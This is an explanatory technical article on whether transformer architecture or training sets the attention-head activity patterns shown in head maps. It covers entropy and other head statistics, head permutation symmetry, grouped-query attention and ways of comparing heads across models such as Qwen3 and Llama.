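# Whether architecture or training sets the activity patterns of attention heads: what comparing models can show

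## Attention heads, model configurations and the question

Large language models such as Qwen3 and Llama are transformers, which are neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. A transformer represents each token as a vector and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to the vector. Attention is the step that passes information from one token to another. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head determines how much a token's vector draws on the tokens before it.

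Some heads put nearly all their weight on a single token, while others spread it over the whole text. A head map shows a statistic such as this spread, averaged over many texts, as a coloured grid with one row per layer and one column per head. The head maps of two models sometimes look very similar and sometimes do not, and researchers have not settled why.

### How one head computes its attention matrix

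Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and the attention formula that most later models keep. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for that pair. With all the queries as rows of a matrix Q and all the keys as rows of K, the head computes

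$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here d_h is the head dimension, the length of each query and key. The softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides the results by their sum, so that every row sums to one. Dividing by the square root of d_h compensates for the dot product of two random vectors varying more the longer they are. Without it, long vectors would push the softmax to extremes where training almost stops making progress. Models that generate text also apply a causal mask, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, so its weight is zero. The result, A, is the head's attention matrix.

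Suppose a head of dimension 4 processes the text "The cat sat", and the query of "sat" has dot products of 4, 2 and 0 with the keys of "The", "cat" and "sat". Dividing these by the square root of 4 gives 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that total gives the last row of the matrix below. For "cat", suppose the query has equal dot products with the keys of "The" and "cat".

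| Reading token | Weight on "The" | Weight on "cat" | Weight on "sat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| sat | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The first row is the same in every head, since the first token has only itself to draw on.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the next three steps. The head computes a value vector for each token. It then mixes the values according to the attention matrix, so "sat" receives 0.67 of the value of "The", 0.24 of the value of "cat" and 0.09 of its own. Finally, it multiplies the mixture by an output matrix, which restores the full length, and adds the result to the vector of "sat". The heads of a layer do this independently, and their outputs add up. Because the attention matrix determines only where information comes from, and the value and output matrices determine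 what moves, a head can put 0.67 of its weight on "The" and still transfer almost nothing if the value of "The" is close to zero. A head map drawn from attention matrices alone cannot show whether this has happened.

In the formula, only the mask depends on word order. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a textbook, proves that shuffling the tokens merely shuffles the outputs in the same way. Models therefore need a position encoding. Vaswani and colleagues added sine and cosine waves to the token vectors. Qwen3, like many current models, uses rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so that the score reflects the distance between the two tokens.

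Each row of attention weights must sum to one, so a head always has to put its weight somewhere. Much of it goes to tokens that carry little meaning, usually the first one, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) excludes tokens that receive heavy weight because of their meaning. It also reports that in Llama and other widely used models the first token often takes the largest weight in 98% of heads. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) traces the name to work on processing long streams of text efficiently. Models that kept only the most recent tokens in memory worked until the first few tokens dropped out, and then their prediction error jumped by orders of magnitude. Keeping four initial tokens in memory fixed the problem. Researchers disagree about what the sink is for.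 Some think it gives heads a null position when there is nothing relevant to retrieve, while others think the model uses it to store information for later.

### The numbers that fix a model's shape

A model's configuration is the handful of numbers that set its shape. The table lists them for the 2017 transformer and shows what happens to the head map when each one changes.

| Number | Meaning | Value in 2017 | Effect on the head map |
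|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | Blocks in the stack | 6 | Adds or removes rows |
| Heads per layer | Sets of queries, one per head | 8 | Adds or removes columns |
| Key-value heads | Sets of keys and values | 8 | Shape stays the same |
| Head dimension | Length of a query or key | 64 | Shape stays the same |
| Width | Length of a token's vector | 512 | Shape stays the same |
| Feed-forward size | Inner size of the step that follows attention | 2,048 | Shape stays the same |

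In that first transformer the head dimension was the width divided by the number of heads, so nobody could change one of the three alone. Later designs cut the tie. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) uses Qwen3-style models of 34 to 93 million parameters whose width runs from 96 to 224, and all of them have 32 heads of dimension 128. (They also grow from three layers to six, so their head maps still differ in height.)

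Developers enlarge their models in different ways, which determines which models' head maps can be overlaid. The three sizes in *Ministral 3* (2026) all have 32 heads per layer but have 26, 34 and 40 layers. The OLMo3 shapes in *ArchSpace* (2026) range from 8 to 32 heads per layer. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists two pairs of models with matching layouts. The 0.6B and 1.7B models (B for billion parameters) both have 28 layers of 16 heads, and the 4B and 8B models both have 36 layers of 32. Within each pair, every cell of one map has a counterpart in the other, with 448 cells per map in the first pair and 1,152 in the second.

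A model that generates text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the key-value cache, and loading this cache at every step takes time. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, proposed grouped-query attention, which divides the heads of a layer into groups that each share one key-value head, meaning one set of keys and one set of values. The older multi-query attention is the case with one group per layer, and ordinary attention is the case with as many groups as heads. They converted T5-XXL, a Google model, to eight groups. The converted model averaged 47.1 over their tasks and took 0.28 seconds per sample, compared with 47.2 and 1.51 seconds for the original. *HydraHead* (2026) describes grouped-query attention as the predominant design in modern language models.

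In each layer of Qwen3-0.6B, 16 heads share 8 sets of keys and values, with two heads per set. Each head still has its own queries, so it has its own attention matrix and its own cell in the map. But two heads that share a set compare their queries with the same keys, which may limit how much their attention matrices can differ.

### Families, training stages and seeds

A model family is a set of models that one developer releases under one name, usually with the same data, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and training recipe. The dense Qwen3 family has six models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. They share one tokenizer and went through the same three pretraining stages on a dataset of about 36 trillion tokens.

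A base model has had only pretraining, in which it is trained to predict the next token. Qwen's page for Qwen3-0.6B-Base lists its training stage as "Pretraining". An instruct model has been trained further to answer requests, typically on example conversations and by reinforcement learning. For the smaller Qwen3 models, this later stage also included distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. A base model and its instruct version have the same configuration but differ in training.

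The seed is the number that sets the random starting weights of a training run and often the order of the data. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, use ten runs of Pythia-410M, a small open model, that differ only in the pretraining seed. The runs share the same data, recipe and architecture, so any differences among them come from chance in training.

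### The question and its parts

Does a model's architecture determine the pattern in its head map, so that almost any training run would produce the same one, or could the same architecture have ended up with a different pattern through training?

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Growing Transformer*, take the first view. They mapped attention entropy, a measure of how spread out a head's attention is, and found similar maps in two Qwen3 models of different width and a different map in a Llama model. They call attention entropy "a stable architectural attribute". *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025), which maps heads by the kind of reasoning they serve, also found similarities within the Llama, Qwen3 and Yi families, but attributed them to shared design and similar pretraining data together. Both explanations fit the results, because models in a family share a design and have similar pretraining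 data. Comparing more public models at random does not help much either. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) notes that architecture, family, size, training and post-training all vary together in its own collection.

The question is difficult partly because "architecture" has several meanings. It may mean the configuration, or it may mean the attention mechanism, which can change even when every number in the configuration stays the same. Qwen3, for instance, normalises its queries and keys before scoring them, which Qwen2 did not. Newer designs change the mechanism more. In the OLMo3 models of *ArchSpace*, three out of four layers attend only within a window of 4,096 tokens. In its Qwen3.5 models, three out of four layers use Gated DeltaNet, which replaces softmax attention with a running memory of fixed size, so those layers have no ordinary attention matrix to map. "Architecture" may also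 mean position encoding, which is harder to separate from training because it can change partway through. The Qwen Team raised the base frequency of RoPE from 10,000 to 1,000,000 for the last stage of pretraining, when the model had already seen most of its data.

"Training" also covers several things, including the data, the objective, the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), the length of the run and the seed. These may not matter equally. If a pattern stayed the same under every seed but changed with the data, someone who had compared only seeds would wrongly conclude that architecture determined it.

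"Pattern" has three senses, which a small example can distinguish. Suppose one model has a layer of four heads with attention entropies of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9.

| Model | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Layer mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

All three models have the same layer mean. The sequence of these means from the first layer to the last is the layer profile. A and C also have the same spread of values within the layer, while B has no spread. But A and C differ in every cell, because the heads that concentrate have different numbers in each. Chen and colleagues use layer averages, the variance among the heads of a layer, and individual heads by number.

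The answer may well differ from one sense to the next. Depth is part of the architecture, so a layer profile that follows depth would not be very surprising. But reordering the heads within a layer, along with their weights, leaves the model's output unchanged, so an ordinary configuration gives no reason why head 7 rather than head 12 should take a given role. If two separately trained models do agree head by head, the configuration alone is a poor explanation.

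### Why it matters in practice

Much research on attention heads is about particular heads in particular models. Chen and colleagues switched off four heads in Qwen3-0.6B, three in the first layer and one in the second, all with high attention entropy. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 32 to 7. Switching off randomly chosen heads left it between 27 and 37. Whether the heads in the same four positions matter in Qwen3-1.7B, or in a second training run of Qwen3-0.6B, depends on what sets the pattern in the numbered sense. A looser finding, such as that early layers contain a few heads of this sort, requires only that the spread within layers carry over.

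The other use is to apply a small model's attention patterns to a large model. *SmallKV* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses the attention of Qwen2-0.5B to choose which tokens Qwen2-7B should keep in its key-value cache. It matches each head of the large model to the most similar head of the small one, and the average cosine similarity is 0.947 (1 means identical direction). *IAM* (Zhao, Li and Zhao, 2025) goes further and replaces some of Qwen2-72B's attention matrices with those of a small model, which cuts the key-value cache by about 22%.

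These methods don't need head numbers to match across models, because they search for a partner for every head and repeat the search for each prompt. Reading a head's role directly from a small model's map would require a much closer correspondence. The similarity also seems to weaken outside the family. *IAM* reports a similarity of 0.954 between Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-72B but 0.568 between Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-72B, which differ in tokenizer, data and design. It speculates that the similarity within a family may come from the shared architecture, the shared training corpus, distillation from larger models, and redundancy among the large model's heads, but none of its experiments separates these explanations.

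## Choosing a statistic for each head

In a text of 1,000 tokens, each head assigns about 500,000 attention weights. A head map keeps only one number per head, so whether two maps look alike depends partly on which number the researcher chose. For example, the heads of two models may concentrate their attention to a similar degree but on different positions.

### Attention entropy

Chen and colleagues compute attention entropy, their measure of spread, from the last row of the attention matrix, in which the final token draws on the whole text. For a text of N tokens, their length-normalised attention entropy is

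$$E = -\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} A_{N,j}\,\log A_{N,j}$$

where A_{N,j} is the weight that the last token gives to token j. The sum without the division is the raw entropy. It can't exceed log N, which it reaches when all the weights are equal, so E always lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a head gives the four tokens of a text weights of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. With natural logarithms, the first weight contributes 0.138 to the entropy and each of the others 0.150, for a total of 0.588. Dividing this by the logarithm of 4, which is 1.386, gives an E of about 0.42. Four weights of 0.25 contribute 0.347 each, for a total of 1.386 and an E of 1. If one token had all the weight, E would be 0.

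The entropy is 0.42 whichever token receives the attention weight of 0.85. A head that attends mostly to an attention sink can therefore have the same entropy as a head that attends mostly to the one relevant word.

Dividing entropy by log N also does not remove the effect of text length. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that a head spreading its weight evenly over k of N tokens has a normalised entropy of log k divided by log N, which falls as the text grows. A head that always attends evenly to ten tokens would score 0.53 on a text of 78 tokens and 0.28 on one of 3,760, the average lengths in the shortest and longest of the 11 tasks that Chen and colleagues used.

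### First-token weight, distance, output norm and task scores

The average weight on the first token is the mean of the attention matrix's first column. In the "The cat sat" example, it is the mean of 1, 0.50 and 0.67, or 0.72. This measures an attention sink directly, but only if the sink is the first token. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 ways of scoring heads in 14 models. On a sample question, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B used the first token as a sink, Qwen2.5-7B tended to use the second, and OLMo-2-7B used two tokens. A map of first-token weights would make the two Qwen models look more different than they are. The average also depends on the length of the text. A head that spreads its weight evenly scores 0.29 on a text of ten tokens and 0.05 on one of 100, because early tokens, which have few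 others to attend to, make up more of a short text.

Attention distance is the average number of tokens a head looks back, weighted by attention. For "sat" it is 0.67 × 2 + 0.24 × 1 + 0.09 × 0, or 1.58. Heads with different patterns can have the same average. A head that splits its weight evenly between the current token and one 100 tokens back has the same distance as a head that always looks back 50. A sink on the first token also inflates the average, especially in longer texts. Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025), in *Deconstructing Attention*, avoid both problems by reporting the average weight at fixed distances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 tokens. They read these numbers alongside entropy and first-token weight. If all these scores are low, the head may be concentrating on a few tokens in the middle of the text.

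The norm of a head's output is the length of the vector the head produces after mixing the values. Unlike the attention statistics, it is small when a head puts its weight on tokens with values near zero, but it doesn't identify those tokens. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measure the output before the output matrix, which could shrink or stretch it. Including that matrix barely changed the share of heads they could switch off in three models (8.3% on average, compared with 8.6%).

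A task score measures one specific behaviour. An induction head, for example, continues a repeated sequence. If "A B" occurred earlier and "A" appears again, the head attends to the earlier "B". Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, define the induction score as the average attention weight on such pairs in ordinary text. Other researchers use random strings. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) draws 100 random tokens, repeats them once, and averages over 128 such sequences. With random strings, a head can't rely on meaning or grammar, but the test also excludes looser kinds of matching. In Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, Luger and colleagues found a head that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", which the induction score doesn't count because the head matches the sound instead of the token.

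A head can also have several unrelated behaviors. Another head in the same model links the two pieces of a year such as 1776, links the pieces of long words, and attends from one line break to the previous one. A score for any one of these behaviors would leave out the other two.

### The last token or all tokens

Chen and colleagues use only the last token because, they argue, the model gathers all the preceding context there to predict what comes next. *Integral Transformer* (2025) makes the same choice because the last token attends to the most tokens. That is correct, but during training the model also predicts the next token from every earlier one, so the last token has no special role in the objective. It does differ in its place in the prompt. In the format that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues use for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, every prompt ends with "Answer:", so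 a last-token map would show how heads behave only at that word.

Chen and colleagues also argue that the last token is a stable summary because entropy rises smoothly along a text, citing *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). But the curve in that paper is an average over all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, so it could rise smoothly even if the entropy of individual heads jumps up and down. The curve also shows raw entropy, whose maximum rises with every token.

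Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Rigid to Dynamic*, plotted single heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Many of the heads fluctuate from one reading token to the next, while others stay below 0.00001 throughout. In the Llama model, the same head could stay near zero on one input and fluctuate on another. That comparison used a compressed attention matrix, with blocks in place of single tokens, so the exact values would differ in a full one. These fluctuations mean the argument from smoothness doesn't hold for a single cell of a head map.

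Using one row also takes less computation, which matters to Chen and colleagues because their method measures entropy repeatedly during training. Someone comparing two finished models measures each only once and can usually use every row.

The last-token map may still be reliable for what it measures. Chen and colleagues average over 100 items from each of 11 tasks, which should smooth out much of the fluctuation. But they give no all-token map for comparison, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds in the middle of a text.

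When the statistic uses all tokens in a causal model, each row's entropy has to be divided by that row's own maximum. The third token can attend to only three tokens, so its row's entropy is divided by log 3. The first row has to be left out because its entropy and maximum are both zero. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) divides every row's entropy by the same number because it studies protein language models in which every token can attend to the whole sequence. In the "The cat sat" example, the normalised entropy is 1 for "cat" and about 0.75 for "sat", so the last-token value is 0.75 and the all-token value is 0.88. Dividing both rows by log 3 would give an all-token value of 0.69.

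The result also depends on whether entropy is computed before or after averaging. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) computes entropy for each sample before averaging, and warns against averaging the attention matrices first. Suppose a head puts all its weight on the first of two tokens in one text and on the second in another. Its entropy is 0 both times, but the averaged matrix has two weights of 0.5 and an entropy of 1. Averaging across heads has the same effect. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) averages the attention of a layer's heads before computing entropy, so a layer profile made this way would not match one made by averaging the heads' entropies.

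### Which texts, and how long

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call a head inactive if the model performs about as well with that head's output set to zero. They chose thresholds that would mark 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct as inactive on three datasets: MMLU, PIQA (questions about everyday physical tasks) and WinoGrande (puzzles about what a pronoun refers to). They did this once with first-token weight, where a high score marks a head as inactive, and once with output norm divided by the layer's average, where a low score does.

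| Dataset | Threshold for first-token weight | Threshold for output norm |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.077 | 0.457 |
| PIQA | 0.265 | 0.435 |
| WinoGrande | 0.109 | 0.473 |

Across the three datasets, the highest threshold for first-token weight is more than three times the lowest, while the gap for output norm is about 9%. The heads marked by first-token weight also fall in different layers depending on the dataset. On MMLU they are mostly in later layers, including over 60% of the heads in layer 23. On PIQA many are in early layers, including over 50% of the heads in layer 3. With output norm, the share of heads marked in each layer stays about the same on all three datasets. A reader could easily mistake the first-token results from MMLU and PIQA for results from two different models.

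The comparison somewhat favors output norm over first-token weight. Only output norm was divided by the layer's average, which makes it harder for one layer to supply most of the marked heads. The prompts also differ in length, since the MMLU prompts contain five worked examples and run to about 3,000 tokens, while the PIQA prompts contain no examples. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues show separately that first-token weight marks fewer heads of this model as a text gets longer, so some of the apparent effect of content is probably an effect of length.

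Entropy can change a lot with context length even when the reading token stays the same. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, put increasing amounts of text before the same tokens in a small model with ordinary full attention. Raw entropy differed from its value at about 8,000 tokens by an average of 0.71 at twice that length, 1.66 at four times and 2.64 at eight times. Dividing by log N could cancel at most 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08 of these changes, respectively. But the model was trained only on contexts of up to 8,000 tokens, so unfamiliar lengths may account for part of the shift.

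The simplest remedy is to cut every text to the same length and give both models the same texts. Chen and colleagues did not fix the length. Five of their tasks average under 170 tokens and six average over 3,000. The two Qwen3 models share a tokenizer and were given the same tasks, so the resulting bias affects both equally. A Llama model splits the same texts into a different number of tokens, but for a head that attends evenly to a fixed number of tokens, 10% more tokens in the text would lower the normalised entropy by only about 2%.

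### Weighting by values and dividing by layer averages

One can allow for tokens whose values are close to zero by multiplying each weight by the norm of the token's value, as Chen and colleagues do when they trace what a single head passes on. Suppose the weights are again 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, and the first token is a sink with a value norm of 0.1, while the other three have norms of 2. The products are 0.085, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Rescaled to sum to one, they have a normalised entropy of almost exactly 1, compared with 0.42 for the plain weights.

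The plain version of the statistic describes where the head attends, while the weighted version describes where its output comes from. The plain version is the natural choice for a question about attention patterns, but two heads that differ only in how much attention they put on a sink may have nearly the same function.

Norms vary so much with depth that raw values are hard to compare across layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, a value norm of 1.0 can be the largest in the first layer and the smallest in the last. Dividing each score by the average for its layer removes these differences, but every layer then averages exactly 1, so any two models would have the same flat layer profile. A map made this way can therefore only support claims about the spread within layers or about individual heads.

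### How little the scores agree

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues get their 12 scores from six measures, each taken with and without division by the layer's average. The six are first-token weight, attention entropy, the norm of the first token's value, the average value norm, the output norm at the last token and the average output norm. To see whether the scores pick out the same heads, the researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B on 100 educational web pages and set each score's threshold to mark about 10% of heads. For each pair of scores, they divided the number of heads marked by both by the number marked by at least one.

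The highest overlap for any pair of scores was 0.58, between the output norm at the last token and the output norm averaged over all tokens. In a model with 1,024 heads, these two scores would share about 75 of the 102 heads each selects, so using only the last token changes more than a quarter of the selection. Of the heads selected using first-token weight with layer division, about 61% are also selected without it. For each of the other ten scores, the share was under 19%, compared with about 10% expected from random selection.

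These figures cover only the extreme tenth of heads, and two maps can look broadly similar yet differ at the extremes. But researchers often single out extreme heads, as Chen and colleagues did with the four high-entropy heads they switched off.

Output norm was usually better than first-token weight at finding heads that a model can do without. Using first-token weight, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could switch off an average of 4.6% of heads while keeping MMLU accuracy within about one percentage point of the original. Using the best of the other 11 scores for each model, they could switch off 12.2%. Choosing the best of 11 inflates the second figure, but a single score, the head's average output norm divided by its layer's average, was best in eight of the 14 models. First-token weight was best in three. These results do not show that output norm is the right statistic for every head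 map, because whether a model needs a head is a separate question from where the head attends.

### Checking whether a map repeats

Before comparing two models, it is worth checking that one model's map is similar when drawn from different texts. This means splitting the texts at random into two halves, drawing a map from each, and computing the Spearman correlation between the two maps. The correlation is 1 if both maps put the heads in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

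Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, ran this check on three small models with 64 documents in each half, all cut to 128 tokens. The similarity between a head's output and the value of the token that is reading had a correlation of at least 0.99 between halves. They also measured how much the model's prediction error changed when they removed the matching part of a head's output, one head at a time. The correlations for this change were lower, at 0.80 in GPT-2, 0.42 in Pythia-160M and 0.53 in Pythia-410M. The paper treats a correlation of 0.6 or more as reliable and anything below 0.3 as too noisy to interpret.

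Poor repeatability also limits how similar two models can appear. Basavaraj and Kumar use the square root of the product of two measurements' repeatabilities as a rough guide to the highest correlation to expect between them. If each model's map has a repeatability of 0.6, the estimated maximum is also 0.6, so a correlation of 0.55 between the models would be a close match.

A high correlation over the whole grid can come from depth alone. If a model's early layers all have high entropy and its later layers all have low entropy, the correlation will be high even when the order of heads within each layer is random. Claims about individual heads therefore also require computing the correlation within each layer.

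Random halves also come from the same mixture of texts, so the first-token map of OLMo-2-7B-Instruct could pass this test on MMLU and still look quite different on PIQA. A stricter test compares different datasets, with all texts cut to the same length. *Intrinsic Attention as Navigator* (2026) did something similar with 2,000 questions from each of two datasets, using its own score to pick the top eight heads of one layer. With enough questions, both datasets gave the same eight heads, but both consist of questions that take several steps to answer, so they are more alike than exam questions and pronoun puzzles are.

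## Matching heads between two models

A researcher can compare two maps of the same model cell by cell, because head 7 of a layer is the same head in both. In two separately trained models, heads with the same number may have nothing else in common. Whether they correspond depends on how the model uses the number and on how training begins.

### Reordering the heads of a layer

The output of an attention layer is a sum with one term for each head. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, give a formula for one layer that amounts to

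$$\mathrm{MHA}(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{H} A_i\, X\, W_{V,i}\, W_{O,i}$$

Here X holds the token vectors, H is the number of heads, A_i is the attention matrix of head i, and W_{V,i} and W_{O,i} are that head's value and output matrices. Its query and key matrices affect the sum only through A_i. The layer has head permutation symmetry, which means that reordering its heads doesn't change its output. For example, swapping all the matrices of heads 3 and 7 only changes the order of the terms in the sum, so the model makes the same predictions.

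A program usually places the heads' outputs side by side and multiplies them by one large output matrix, which has a slice for each head. *Motion-Compensated Weight Compression* (2026) derives the symmetry in this form. When the heads are reordered, the slices have to be reordered in the same way, or head 3's output might be multiplied by head 7's slice. A layer of 16 heads has about 21 trillion possible orders, and each layer can be reordered independently of the other layers.

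Other changes to the weights also leave the output unchanged. For example, doubling a head's queries and halving its keys gives the same scores. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that, apart from a negligible set of special cases, two attention layers with the same output differ only in the order of their heads and by changes of this kind inside each head. Rotary position embeddings allow fewer changes inside a head, but the heads can still be in any order. None of the changes inside a head affect its attention matrix, so two such layers have the same attention entropies, possibly in a different order.

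Doubling a head's values and halving its output matrix doesn't change the model's predictions. But it doubles the norm of the head's output if that norm is measured before the output matrix, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues do. Two models could therefore have different maps of this norm even if all their heads did the same thing. Measuring the norm after the output matrix avoids the problem.

### Heads that share keys and values

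Grouped-query attention restricts how heads can be reordered. In Qwen3-0.6B, each set of keys and values serves two heads. Heads that share a set normally have consecutive numbers, as in *More Value per Key* (2026), so heads 1 and 2 use the first set and heads 3 and 4 use the second. Swapping heads 1 and 2 doesn't change the output, because both use the same keys and values. Neither does swapping the whole first group with the second, including their keys and values. But swapping only heads 2 and 3 would change the output, because each head would compare its queries with the wrong keys.

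In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) allow for reordering heads both within and across groups. A layer with eight groups of two heads has about 10 million permitted orders, compared with 21 trillion if the 16 heads could be ordered freely, but any head can still end up in any position.

In *VFold*, Verma, Kim and colleagues (2026) reorder whole groups in three models, including Qwen3-8B, to make the values of neighbouring layers easier to merge. They note that the two other steps that might distinguish between heads treat them all the same way: rotary embeddings apply the same rotations to every head's queries and keys, and the normalisation of queries and keys uses the same weights for every head.

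### Why head numbers should not agree

The symmetry alone doesn't rule out agreement between models, since training might always put the heads in the same order. Ruling that out also requires looking at how training starts and proceeds.

Suppose a layer has four heads, and in one training run only head 3 learns to concentrate its attention. Swapping heads 1 and 3 in that run's starting weights gives another possible start. If the developer drew every head's weights from the same distribution, this start was exactly as likely as the original. If the training procedure also doesn't depend on head numbers, training from the swapped start gives the same final model with heads 1 and 3 swapped. Head 1 was therefore as likely as head 3 to be the one that concentrates its attention. The same reasoning applies to heads 2 and 4, so each head had a one in four chance.

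If a second model started independently, every order of the heads within a layer is equally likely. The correlation between the two models' head statistics within a layer, compared position by position, is therefore zero when averaged over many such pairs. This also holds for grouped-query attention, because reordering the groups and the heads inside them can still move any head to any position. The two models can still agree on each layer's average, which doesn't depend on the order of its heads.

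*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) proves a general form of this argument. The proof requires that relabelling leaves the distribution of starting weights unchanged, and that relabelling before training has the same effect as relabelling after it. The paper applies the proof to feed-forward units, but attention heads in an ordinary transformer also meet both conditions. Common optimisers such as Adam meet the second condition because they update each weight without regard to its position.

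Zhu and colleagues also trained two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models on the same data but with different starting weights and data order. At four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens, they tested whether feed-forward units with the same number had similar weights. The p-values, the chance that independent models would agree at least this much, ranged from 0.64 to 0.82, so the test found no evidence of a match. This fits the argument, but the runs were short and the test did not cover attention heads.

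Trott writes in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that a head's index within its layer is arbitrary but the layer itself is not, "except in some modified architectures". Architecture alone therefore can't determine what the head at a given index does, but it may still ensure that the second layer of nearly every trained model contains one concentrated head.

### When head numbers do carry meaning

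ALiBi, a position encoding, is one such modification. It lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens, at a fixed rate for each head. With eight heads, the rate is 1/2 for the first head and halves with each following head, down to 1/256 for the eighth. For a token ten positions back, this subtracts 5 from the score in the first head and 0.04 in the eighth. Before the softmax rescales the row, that multiplies the token's weight by 0.007 and 0.96, respectively. The first head will therefore tend to attend to nearby tokens in any model with this encoding, so the architecture sets part of how attention patterns vary with head number. Qwen3 and Llama use rotary embeddings, so this doesn't apply to them.

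A training procedure could also treat heads differently, for instance by giving each head number its own learning rate. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, is a milder case. Zhu and colleagues show that the exact form of their argument fails for any fixed sequence of dropout choices, but that the argument still holds when those choices are random too.

Two models may also share their starting weights. If both start with the same head 7, their final heads numbered 7 may still resemble each other, so Zhang and Goldstein count such models as related even if nobody copied weights after training began. The training error is the same for every equivalent version of a model, so reducing it does not push the optimiser from one version to another. This is harder to prove for AdamW, a common variant of Adam, but in practice Zhang and Goldstein's method can still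 be used to identify related models after trillions of further training tokens.

Finally, one model may descend from another. Fine-tuning starts from a finished model and normally keeps its heads in the same order. Zhang and Goldstein report that the order was preserved in every model in LeaFBench, a benchmark for detecting copied models, and that exceptions are extremely rare. Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs from the order of their feed-forward units. One of these models, Llemma, was derived from Llama 2 through training on another 750 billion tokens.

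Models of different sizes can also be related, because a developer can prune a large model into a smaller one or use a small model's weights to initialize a larger one. Zhu and colleagues identified which layers of Llama-3.1-8B had supplied the layers of Llama-3.2-3B. In a model family built this way, similar attention patterns could come from copied weights.

A small model distilled only from a large model's outputs receives no information about the order of the large model's heads, since every order gives the same predictions. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat a distilled model as independent if its starting weights were independent. Distillation couldn't by itself make the head numbers of the smaller Qwen3 models agree, though it might make the contents of their layers more alike.

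### How a whole-grid correlation can mislead

The following values are invented. Models A and B each have two layers of four heads, and the cells hold attention entropies.

| Layer and model | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, A | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Layer 1, B | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Layer 2, A | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Layer 2, B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

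On an ordinary colour scale, both maps would look almost the same, with one dark row and one pale row. The Pearson correlation over all eight cells, which measures how closely the values follow a straight line, is about 0.99. Within each layer it is about -0.71, because the head with the highest entropy in A has the lowest in B. Sorting the values within each layer would make the two maps identical.

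Nearly all of the 0.99 correlation over the grid comes from the gap of 0.70 between the layers, so it stays above 0.98 however A's heads are ordered within their layers. Spearman correlation is less affected here, but its value of 0.57 over the grid still hides the disagreement within each layer, where it is -0.80.

The negative correlation doesn't mean that the models are opposites either, because a single layer would often have a correlation this low by chance. Of the 24 possible orders of four heads, four give -0.71 or lower. A natural reading is that the models have the same layer profile and the same spread within layers, but that heads with the same number don't correspond.

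### Relative-depth bins

Averaging over heads is one way to compare models without relying on head numbers. Maiorca and colleagues assume that heads in different models do not correspond to each other, and sort heads into ten bins by relative depth (the layer's number divided by the number of layers). Layer 14 of 28 and layer 18 of 36 are both halfway up, so their heads go into the same bin. This allows comparison between models with different numbers of layers and different numbers of heads per layer.

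Grouping layers into ten bins leaves only a coarse layer profile. In a 28-layer model, each bin combines two or three layers, so a sharp change between neighbouring layers may disappear. Ten values are also few for a correlation. Two unrelated sets of ten have a Pearson correlation of 0.55 or more about one time in 20, and more often when both profiles rise or fall smoothly with depth. If two models have the same number of layers, comparing their layers directly is better.

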